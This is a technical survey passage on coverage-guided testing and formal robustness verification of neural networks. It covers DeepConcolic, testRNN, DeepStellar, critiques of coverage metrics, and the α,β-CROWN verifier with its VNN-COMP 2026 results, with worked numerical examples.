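Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, describe DeepConcolic, which they developed at Oxford and Liverpool with some funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic": the tool alternates between running the network on actual inputs and solving equations to find new ones. It can start from a single image and repeats four steps:

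1. Run the network on the tests so far and record which neurons are active.
2. Choose an unmet target and the existing test that comes closest to meeting it.
3. Solve for the nearest input that meets the target.
4. Keep that input if it is close enough to an image whose label is known.

At the end, DeepConcolic checks whether the network gives each test the same class as the nearest labelled image. If the classes differ, the test is an adversarial example.

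The two-input model from the beginning needs only a small extension to show how this works. Let it have two ReLU neurons, with these sums:

u₁ = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1

u₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.9

The score is now the output of neuron 1 minus the output of neuron 2, and the model predicts class A if the score is positive. At x = (1, 0.8), u₁ is 0.6 and u₂ is −0.3. Only neuron 1 is active, so neuron coverage is 50%.

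The unmet target is neuron 2. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by the same amount d raises the sum u₂ by 3d, so a change of 0.1 in each brings u₂ to exactly zero, which DeepConcolic counts as active. The new input, (0.9, 0.9), has a score of 0.1 and is still classified as A. Neuron coverage is now 100%, so the tool stops and reports no failures, although this model fails at every budget above 0.1125.

Sign-sign coverage does find the failure if the score is treated as the later neuron. The target is to switch neuron 2 on, leave neuron 1 on, and make the score negative. While both neurons are on, the score is 0.9 − 8d, which is negative once d exceeds 0.1125. Neuron 1 stays on until d reaches 0.12, so d = 0.115 meets the target.

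| Input | u₁ | u₂ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 | A |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | A |
| (0.885, 0.915) | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.02 | B |

The example favors sign-sign coverage because changing the sign of the score always changes the class. DeepConcolic applies the criterion to pairs of hidden neurons, and changing a hidden neuron's sign may not change the class.

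The solving step is easy because the network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. DeepConcolic can therefore use linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. To activate a neuron deep in the network, it keeps all neurons in earlier layers in their current states and solves for a suitable input. This can miss inputs that would activate the neuron through a different combination of neuron states. The distance must also be linear, so DeepConcolic can use the maximum norm but not straight-line distance. To limit the number of changed pixels instead, Sun and colleagues used a slower global search, which was too slow for sign-sign coverage.

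DeepConcolic also rescales each layer's values before choosing the nearest target, because layers work on different scales. After rescaling, a neuron at −2 in a layer whose values go down to −100 counts as closer to switching on than a neuron at −1 in a layer whose values only go down to −10.

DeepConcolic changes an input to cover the next uncovered neuron, then checks the predicted class. Unlike PGD, which changes the input to increase the loss, its search does not push the input towards a wrong answer.

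### Results on image networks

Sun and colleagues ran DeepConcolic for up to 12 hours on a 24-core machine, using small networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. On the digits, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage under the maximum norm, compared with 80.8% to 82.7% for DeepXplore. DeepXplore finished in seconds but needs several networks trained for the same task, because it looks for inputs on which they disagree.

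The percentage of generated tests that were adversarial varied widely, with changes limited to either 0.3 of the pixel range under the maximum norm or 100 changed pixels.

| Coverage target | Digits, maximum norm | Photographs, maximum norm | Digits, changed pixels | Photographs, changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 5.59 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02 | 0.36 | – | – |
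| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20 | 7.71 | 0.09 | 4.13 |

Some of the adversarial examples changed pixel values by only 1/255, so they are evidence of fragility. But the strictest criterion, sign-sign coverage, produced the fewest, with one adversarial example in 5,000 tests on digits. For neuron coverage, changing the distance measure cut the share of adversarial tests on the same digit network from 13.93% to 0.53%.

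A tester can't tell from this table whether coverage helped, because Sun and colleagues didn't run PGD or random noise on the same images with the same budget as a baseline for the 13.93%.

Another experiment did compare DeepConcolic with random search, this time at finding pairs of nearby inputs with very different outputs. The ratio of output change to input change directly measures fragility. Around one digit, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38. This is the most convincing result in the paper, but DeepConcolic's search maximised the ratio and ignored which neurons were active, so it is closer to an attack than to coverage testing.

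### What an LSTM remembers

testRNN applies coverage to recurrent networks. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed it mainly at Liverpool. One of them works at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which also paid for part of the research.

An LSTM keeps a list of memory values. At each step it reads the next piece of the sequence and computes three gates, each between 0 and 1, for every value:

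- The forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep.
- The input gate sets how much new content to add.
- The output gate sets how much of the memory to pass on as the step's output.

Suppose a memory value is 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new content is −0.4. The memory becomes 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6. With an output gate of 0.5, the output is 0.5 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.46, where tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

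Small changes in a gate build up over time. If nothing new arrives for ten steps, a memory value keeps 35% of its size with a forget gate of 0.9 but only 11% with a forget gate of 0.8.

Neuron coverage says very little about such a network. When Huang and colleagues generated 5,000 tests from images of a single digit, they already covered 93% of the neurons in their digit LSTM. Neuron coverage also ignores the order of events. They therefore defined three new metrics:

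- **Boundary coverage** has one target per time step. At that step, some test must push the average forget gate at least 80% of the way from the lowest to the highest value seen on the training data.
- **Step-wise coverage** has a similar target for the change in the output since the previous step, with a threshold of 60%.
- **Temporal coverage** follows the output over a stretch of the sequence. testRNN cuts the stretch into five segments, averages each one and labels it low, medium or high. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns, and the metric is the share that the tests produce.

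The digit LSTM reads an image one row of pixels at a time, and the experiments cover rows 4 to 24. Boundary coverage and step-wise coverage therefore have only 21 targets each, which makes 100% coverage less impressive.

### Generating tests by mutation

testRNN starts from ordinary inputs and changes them at random. For digits and video it adds noise to the pixels. For film reviews it replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, swaps or deletes words. For a model that reads molecules as strings of symbols, it rewrites the string in another form that describes the same molecule.

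When random changes stop raising coverage, testRNN switches to a genetic algorithm. Suppose the target for the average forget gate at row 10 is 0.8, and the best test so far reaches 0.7 on the same scale. testRNN makes many altered copies of that test, keeps those that come closest to the target, and alters them again until one reaches it or the attempts run out. The method needs the network's internal values but no gradients, so it also works on text.

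Huang and colleagues compared random with targeted mutation on four tasks, starting from 200 inputs each time. The arrows run from random to targeted.

| Task | Tests | Adversarial examples | Boundary coverage | Step-wise coverage | Temporal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 226 → 244 | 57% → 100% | 52% → 100% | 66% → 79% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 10,000 | 308 → 367 | 84% → 100% | 40% → 58% | 77% → 82% |
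| Fat solubility of molecules | 2,000 | 812 → 834 | 95% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 95% |
| Human actions in video | 10,000 | 3,613 → 4,201 | 82% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 31% → 66% |

Targeted mutation clearly raises coverage but adds few adversarial examples. On digits, two coverage metrics nearly doubled, while the number of adversarial examples rose by 8%. Those examples came from 32 of the starting images, up from 18. Part of the gain may come from larger perturbations, whose average size grew by 27% on digits and 21% on video. On film reviews, the average perturbation shrank and the number of adversarial examples still rose by 19%, so that result is better evidence for the targeted method.

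Some of the failures may not be real. Deleting a random word can remove the "not" from "not good", in which case the model should change its answer. The molecule model predicts a number instead of a class, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how far the number has to move to count as an adversarial example. They also give a distance limit of 0.01 for digits but report average perturbations above 1, so the two figures must be on different scales.

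For two starting digits, testRNN's adversarial examples lay less than half as far from the original as those from older gradient attacks on recurrent networks, and they varied more in direction. This variety helps a developer who wants to find and repair many weaknesses, but it matters less for a worst-case test, where one failure per image is enough. Ruling out failures altogether would require a verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

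### DeepStellar's finite-state model

DeepStellar is the main rival to testRNN. Du, Xie and colleagues explain in *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network* how it reduces an RNN's memory to a limited number of states. DeepStellar runs the training data through the network and records the memory at every step, which for their digit LSTM is a list of 128 numbers. It finds the few directions in which these lists vary most and divides each direction into equal intervals. Three directions with ten intervals each give 1,000 boxes, and each box is one state.

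DeepStellar then counts how often the network moves from one box to another. These counts define a Markov chain with the boxes as its states, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. State coverage is the share of states that the tests reach, and transition coverage is the share of transitions between states that they trigger.

On the digit LSTM, Du and colleagues generated tests in several ways.

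| Method | State coverage | Transition coverage | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| DeepTest, guided by neuron coverage | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |

Du and colleagues emphasise that DeepStellar found around 300 times as many adversarial examples as DeepTest. But the tests with the highest transition coverage found fewer than half as many adversarial examples as the tests guided by states. The random tests also had higher transition coverage than the state-guided tests, yet found only about a fortieth as many adversarial examples. Some part of the guided search was very effective on this network, but transition coverage doesn't predict how many failures a run will find.

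DeepStellar can also flag adversarial inputs, by checking whether an input visits the same states as typical inputs of the predicted class. Du and colleagues report up to 97% "accuracy" on digits and 89% on a speech recogniser, but the figures in their table measure the chance that a random adversarial input looks more suspicious than a random ordinary one.

Huang and colleagues later ran testRNN and DeepStellar on a digit-classification LSTM, generating 100,000 tests from 100 images. DeepStellar found 1,588 adversarial examples when guided by states and 1,661 when guided by transitions. testRNN found 1,778 with random mutation and 1,830 with targeted mutation. Coverage therefore explains little of testRNN's lead over DeepStellar, since it added only 52 examples, or 3%.

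DeepStellar's totals here are also far below the 87,596 that its developers reported. The seeds, distance limits and test budgets probably differed, so readers can't combine the two sets of results.

The tools' coverage figures are easier to interpret, and they support the claim that testRNN's metrics are harder to satisfy than DeepStellar's, at least on digits, the only task in the comparison. testRNN's tests visited 78% of DeepStellar's states, close to the 80% to 82% that DeepStellar's own tests visited, but DeepStellar's tests met at most 24% of the targets for any testRNN metric.

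### Whether coverage finds faults

Critics questioned coverage-guided testing early on. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the space that these criteria divide up. If so, any tool that searches for adversarial examples will find some, and its developers may wrongly credit coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the two are only weakly correlated.

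In a larger experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues gave PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack a second goal of spreading activity evenly over the neurons in a layer, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the strength of this goal, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for eight networks that recognise digits, classify photographs or steer a car. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage were better in three ways. Each row of the table covers 64 correlations.

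| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeed more often | 2 | 33 |
| Images look more natural | 1 | 44 |
| Predictions are spread evenly over the classes | 3 | 21 |

An experiment with images of digits shows that a tool can raise coverage without improving the tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them until coverage had risen by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of them as 8s. Images of 8s activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to alter images until the network classified them as 8s.

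They also point out that a single image with a car and a stop sign can activate both the "car" neuron and the "stop sign" neuron. Testing either object alone then adds no coverage of these neurons, so a tool that only maximises coverage may skip those tests. The same problem occurs in the two-neuron model, where the input (0.9, 0.9) alone activates both neurons and gives 100% coverage.

The abstract's claim that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected" is stronger than the data support. The attacks' average success rate did fall from 65% to 35% as the second goal got stronger, but an attack optimized for two goals will usually do worse at each. Averaged over the networks, most correlations with attack success were close to zero. The experiment is good evidence that neuron coverage doesn't predict how many failures a test suite will find, and weaker evidence that raising it does harm.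 Harel-Canada and colleagues write that they found a lack of correlation and don't consider neuron coverage useless.

Every suite also had the same number of images, whereas software testers normally raise coverage by adding tests. The experiment tested only neuron coverage, so its findings don't necessarily apply to sign-sign coverage or testRNN's metrics.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied retraining a network on the failures that testing reveals, the closest equivalent to fixing bugs in ordinary software. With eight models and three data sets, they found that more coverage didn't steadily produce a more robust model. Tests from coverage-guided tools usually changed the images more, and more visibly, than gradient attacks did. Models retrained on those tests resisted the same tool but still failed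 under PGD, and models retrained on PGD examples still failed on the coverage-guided tests.

### The defenders' replies

Huang and colleagues answer that coverage doesn't need to track adversarial examples, which are only one kind of defect. They think a tester with a limited budget should look for varied, natural defects, since fixing those improves the product most. They cite the retraining results as support, reasoning that if each kind of training leaves the other kind of failure in place, the two methods find different weaknesses and a developer would want both.

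This is a reasonable account of what coverage could be for, but it doesn't fit well with their own experiments, which mostly use adversarial examples to judge whether the metrics work. Their evidence on another kind of defect comes from a digit model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone had trained into it. Coverage rose for images with the trigger but not for clean images. However, a tester must already have images with the trigger to run that check.

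Another of their results shows that high coverage does not mean a model is robust, because coverage describes the tests. Two molecule models both reached 95% temporal coverage, but 37% of the tests were adversarial for one and 1% for the other.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) offer a newer defence in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They argue that both critics and supporters have judged coverage by the wrong measure. In ordinary software, a single test can crash a program while covering very little code, and a thorough suite can cover nearly all the code without revealing a fault. A set of adversarial examples is like the crashing test, so researchers shouldn't expect it to have high coverage. Kim and a co-author helped invent an earlier coverage criterion, so they have a stake in the method.

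### Coverage research in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work deals with new criteria, one of which Kim and colleagues critiqued. Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) in 2023 to avoid arbitrary thresholds. It measures how widely the neurons' values vary over the tests, and how they vary together.

Adding tests can lower this figure. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with the values 5 and −5 bring it down to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the first two. Yuan and colleagues therefore ignored any test that lowers the figure, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if the small values come first and 100 if the large ones do. Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test images 20 times, and for one network the lowest result was 10.4% below the highest. In the networks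 they examined, the last layer also contributed more than 89% of the total, so the other layers had little effect on it.

NLC has no maximum either, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. The older criteria don't have these problems, because a neuron that one test has covered stays covered. But someone has to choose their thresholds, as with the 80% and 60% in testRNN's metrics.

Kim and colleagues recommend judging criteria by whether they help to find faults planted in a network, such as a mistake in the training code. They tried this on 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and the same images with small adversarial changes that did not affect the predictions exposed 46. The difference is too small to favour either set, but the result contradicts Yuan and colleagues' assumption that the altered images must be weaker tests. A good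 collection of real faults would be better than planted ones, but Kim and colleagues say nobody has assembled one.

Other researchers still rely on the comparison with software. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) assumes that running more of a program's statements makes testers more likely to find a problem, and looks for the equivalent in neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that researchers had found no strong link between coverage and the effectiveness of a test suite, even for ordinary code.

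Concolic testing still has a modest place in the literature. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) credits Sun and colleagues with bringing it to neural networks, but concludes that current versions are limited because they focus on which neurons are active, a shallow description of what a network does.

The group that built DeepConcolic and testRNN later collected its tools in one public repository under a permissive licence, and has also worked on reinforcement-learning policies. DNNCov is a simpler option for someone who only wants to measure coverage. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) released it in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, with support for neuron coverage, its main variants and MC/DC. They tried it on small image networks and on TaxiNet, a network used in autonomy. DeepStellar is harder to run today because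 it was built on TensorFlow 1.11, and ART dropped support for that generation of TensorFlow in version 1.20.

All these tools need access to the network's internal values. A tester with only black-box access could use input distribution coverage, one of the newer criteria that Kim and colleagues describe. It uses a separate generative model to break the test inputs into features, and measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection, whereas critics of neuron coverage found no such correlation for neuron coverage.

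## α,β-CROWN: proving robustness from the weights

α,β-CROWN, an open-source verifier led by a team at the University of Illinois, uses a network's weights to calculate bounds on its output that hold for every allowed input. Attacks and coverage tools, by contrast, provide results only for the inputs they try.

To prove a classifier robust, a verifier calculates a lower bound on its margin over the whole allowed region. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as the correct class's raw score minus the highest score of any other class. A positive bound proves that the margin stays above zero, so the network is robust in that region. A negative bound doesn't settle whether the network is robust, because the margin's true minimum may still be above zero.

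### Three ways to bound a small network

Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

This is the absolute value of x, so the largest possible output is 1. A verifier has to work that out from the weights.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic adds the two ReLUs' maxima, even though ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1 and ReLU(−x) only at x = −1.

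The second method puts a straight line above each ReLU. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Unlike intervals, the two lines record how each neuron depends on x, so x cancels when the verifier adds them. This leaves y ≤ 1, which is exact.

The third method splits the problem at x = 0. The network is y = x for positive x and y = −x for negative x. Both are at most 1, so this also gives the exact answer, but the verifier must solve two problems instead of one.

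### From the output back to the input

In general, suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If the range doesn't include zero, the ReLU is already a straight line and needs no approximation. If it does, the verifier uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

CROWN, the method at the core of the program, starts at the output and works backwards. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear formula in the previous layer's outputs, and CROWN repeats the step until the formula contains only the network's inputs. Its worst case is easy to calculate with the same rule that gave 5ε in the two-input model.

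The network above is too easy to need the rest of the machinery. A slightly harder one is

h = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), again for x between −1 and 1.

Its true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Suppose the tester has to prove that h stays below 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1. With straight lines,

h ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + α + (0.5 − 2α)x.

Every α gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. With α = 1 the bound is 3, with α = 0 it is 1, and with α = 0.25 the x term vanishes and the bound is 0.75. A large network has thousands of these slopes. α,β-CROWN tunes them by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. The α in its name refers to this tuning, which can stop at any point and still give a valid bound.

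No slope gives an upper bound below 0.75, so the verifier has to split on the sign of x. For x below zero, both neurons are off and h = 0. For x above zero, ReLU(x) is x, and with α = 0.5 the bound becomes 0.5. h stays below 0.6 in both cases, which completes the proof.

Splitting is harder for a neuron deep inside a network, because "this neuron is on" doesn't correspond to a simple range of inputs. The verifier has to carry the condition along as an extra constraint. The absolute-value network shows why. Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on y in the case x ≥ 0, where y = x. If it still minimises over the original range, it gets −1, although the true minimum is 0. But when x is at least zero, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the result, so

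y ≥ x − βx = (1 − β)x.

With β = 1, the bound is 0, which is exact. The multiplier β puts the constraint into the formula, and the program can tune β along with α by gradient descent.

Branch and bound puts these steps together. The verifier bounds the margin over the whole region, and if the bound doesn't prove robustness, it splits the problem in two at a neuron. It does the same with each piece until it has proved them all, found an adversarial example or run out of time. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes the result of such a search as a finite cover of the region, with a bound on each piece. The number of pieces can double with each neuron the verifier splits on, so 30 undecided neurons can produce about a billion pieces. Tight bounds matter because they let the verifier prove most pieces without splitting them further.

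Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reprint the developers' summary of the complete program in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds on graphics cards, tightens them with extra constraints called cutting planes, and can split on functions other than ReLU. For some small networks, it passes the problem to an exact optimiser, which needs a commercial Gurobi licence.

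### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

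α,β-CROWN won in 2026. On the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which an AI coding agent wrote over two months, solved 92%. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, solved 79%.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Cases | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 100% |
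| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 100% |

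Network size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its cases. Some of those cases allowed only one pixel to change, while the transformer cases allowed every pixel to change by 1/255. Transformers also multiply and rescale values in ways that are harder to bound than ReLU. On the traffic-sign networks, the tools found counterexamples but proved no cases robust.

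The organisers of several benchmarks removed the cases that plain CROWN could prove, and the transformer benchmark also leaves out images on which PGD succeeds, so these percentages don't estimate how often the verifier works on a typical image. The results of SuperSimple, an entry that runs PGD and then α-CROWN without any splitting, show the effect. It solved 46% of all the cases. On CIFAR-100, it and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but SuperSimple found no proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 127.

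Another experiment in the competition report is closer to a robustness test. It ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Network and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Out of time | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
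| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| Standard width, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |

AutoAttack could supply only the upper end of these ranges. The two ends are close enough for most purposes at 8/255, but not at 2/255. A buyer who compared only the proved figures at 2/255 would choose the standard network, but the wide one might be more robust, since the upper end of its range is higher. Its proved figure may be lower only because the network is harder to verify.

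### Why recurrent networks are harder

An RNN applies the same layer at every time step, so a verifier can unroll it into an ordinary network with one copy of the layer per step. For the 100-step sensor sequence in the ART example, the unrolled network is 100 layers deep. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) notes that α-CROWN and β-CROWN therefore need more computation as the sequence gets longer. The proof also applies only to the length the tester chose, so a sequence of 101 steps needs a new proof.

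Errors in the bounds also grow with sequence length. Suppose a network's memory is two numbers, p and q, each between −1 and 1, and every step rotates the vector (p, q) by 45 degrees. Rotation doesn't lengthen the vector, but interval arithmetic bounds its new first coordinate, (p − q)/√2, by √2. The intervals therefore widen by a factor of 1.41 at each step and are 32 times too wide after ten steps.

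Linear bounds handle rotation exactly because a rotation is linear. They lose a little precision at every activation function whose input range includes zero, and the recurrent connections carry that loss into all later steps. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) address this loss by splitting the most influential neurons, starting with those at early time steps.

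In Lin and Hong's example, one neuron in the first step has an input between −0.04 and 0.09. At zero, the linear upper bound on its output is about 0.03 above the true ReLU. The correct class scores at least 0.18 and the strongest competing class at most 0.21, so the verifier can't rule out a wrong answer. Splitting the neuron at zero gives two cases. The correct class scores at least 0.23 in the first and 0.27 in the second, while the competing class scores at most 0.19 and 0.17, so both cases are safe. Lin and Hong report that their method certifies more inputs but takes longer. Their experiments cover plain RNNs with ReLU or tanh, but not LSTMs.

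LSTMs are harder because their gates multiply. A ReLU depends on one number, so a line above and a line below are enough. The memory update multiplies a forget gate by the old memory, and both depend on the input. Suppose the gate g lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and the memory c between 1.8 and 2.2. Interval arithmetic puts the product anywhere from 1.44 to 1.98. Planes do better:

1.8g + 0.8c − 1.44 ≤ gc ≤ 1.8g + 0.9c − 1.62.

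In the middle, at g = 0.85 and c = 2, the true product is 1.70 and the planes give 1.69 and 1.71. The gap is small, but it arises for every memory value at every step, and the next step's gates depend on the result.

The gates are curved functions, which makes good planes harder to find. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that products such as sigmoid times tanh form surfaces that are neither convex nor concave, so no simple formula gives the tightest plane. Its tool, Prover, samples points on the surface and uses linear programming to fit planes above and below it. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) introduces DeepPrism, a tool with tighter planes, and reports clear improvements on images and speech.

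### Tools for recurrent networks

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) gave the first robustness guarantees for plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. It passes linear bounds back through the time steps much as CROWN passes them back through layers. It can certify a change to a single frame or word, or to all of them, so it can also show which part of a sequence is most fragile. ART's masks let an attacker choose which parts to change in the same way, but POPQORN gives a guaranteed safe budget for the change. POPQORN has no branch and bound, so when its bound is too loose, the tester gets no answer.

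auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library inside α,β-CROWN, accepts recurrent networks too, and so does PyRAT. NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, works forwards instead. It describes the set of possible values with a centre, some directions and a list of linear constraints, which together are called a star set. A star can rotate without growing, and cutting it at zero keeps it exact for ReLU. With every cut, though, the number of stars can double, so NNV also offers approximate versions. StarV is another tool built on star sets.

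There are no common figures for the sequence length each tool can handle. None of the VNN-COMP networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is recurrent. The closest are convolutional networks with 400 to 800 inputs, which use a window of sensor data to predict how long an aircraft part will last. α,β-CROWN solved all 62 cases in that benchmark. A buyer who needs a proof for an LSTM therefore has to try the tools on that LSTM, at the sequence length it will use.

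### Controllers in a feedback loop

For a neural controller, a proof about a single decision doesn't show that the whole system is safe. One approach is to find a quantity that shrinks at every step. Suppose a state x should return to zero, and the controller and the physics together turn x into 0.7x at each step. The earlier network, y = |x|, measures the distance from zero. Each step changes y by −0.3|x|, which is negative except at zero, so from any starting point between −1 and 1, the state gets 30% closer to zero at every step for as long as the system runs. A function like this is called a Lyapunov function, and it makes it possible to prove how the system behaves over unlimited time by checking a single step from every state in the range.

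α,β-CROWN can answer such one-step questions if the tester combines the controller, the physics and the Lyapunov function into a single network. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 cases, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Apart from Vibecheck, no tool proved any of them. In another benchmark, the verifier has to show that a safety condition holds over the controller's entire range of states instead of a small region around one input, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 cases.

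Both benchmarks have only two to six state variables. The drone's physics is also modeled by a small ReLU network trained to imitate the real equations, so the proof applies to that network. A complete argument would also need a bound on the difference between the network and the real equations.

A controller that uses a camera has far too many inputs for this approach. A benchmark for taxiing aircraft avoids the problem by attaching an image generator to the front of the controller. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. α,β-CROWN determined whether the controller stays close to a simple linear rule in all 60 cases. As with TOOL-VAN's simulated weather, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

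Other tools start from all possible initial states and calculate which states the system could reach after one step, then two, up to a chosen time. NNV and the Technical University of Munich's CORA do this for neural controllers, including ones trained by reinforcement learning. This method doesn't need a Lyapunov function, but its errors build up from step to step, as in an RNN, and the result covers only the chosen period. In 2026, four tools, including CORA and a relative of α,β-CROWN called CROWN-Reach, attempted a shared set of 12 problems of this kind.

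All these methods need the environment's physics as equations or as a neural network. An ordinary simulator, such as a game, usually provides neither, so a verifier can check how a policy trained in it responds to an observation but not what happens next.

### The MathWorks interface

MathWorks sells MATLAB and Simulink, which many engineers use to design control systems. Their R2026a release added an interface to α,β-CROWN that verifies networks in PyTorch or ONNX format. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates the interface on the competition's collision-avoidance networks.

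ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise a pilot which way to turn. Each has five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Ten properties define acceptable advice. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, cases took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 cases within the 116-second limit, taking around two seconds for each of the first few dozen.

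The interface reads the ONNX files and the competition's property files directly, so the networks need no conversion. This removes one risk of verifying a network that differs slightly from the one in the product. The example is also part of a longer MathWorks project, *AI Verification*, which has nine steps, from checking local robustness to placing the networks in a Simulink model of the aircraft. An engineer can check the competition's properties with MathWorks' own tools in step 5 and with α,β-CROWN in step 6. If the two implementations are independent, agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between two runs of ART's code in different test systems.

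The proofs show only that each network gives acceptable advice over stated ranges of inputs. To test whether following that advice keeps aircraft apart, MathWorks simulates the complete system in chosen encounters.

### When a proof is wrong

A bug in a verifier can make its proofs wrong. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for this by planting counterexamples that ordinary attacks don't find, then checking whether any verifier claims that none exist. It reports bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use auto_LiRPA, so one fault in that library could affect both. Its developers fixed the bug that the benchmark revealed.

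Rounding is a more basic problem. Verifiers mostly assume exact arithmetic, but real networks use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 0.6 rounds to 100,000,000. If a network calculates its score by adding 100,000,000 to 0.6 and then subtracting 100,000,000, the score is 0. A verifier that cancels the two large numbers first gets 0.6 and certifies a decision that the deployed network doesn't make.

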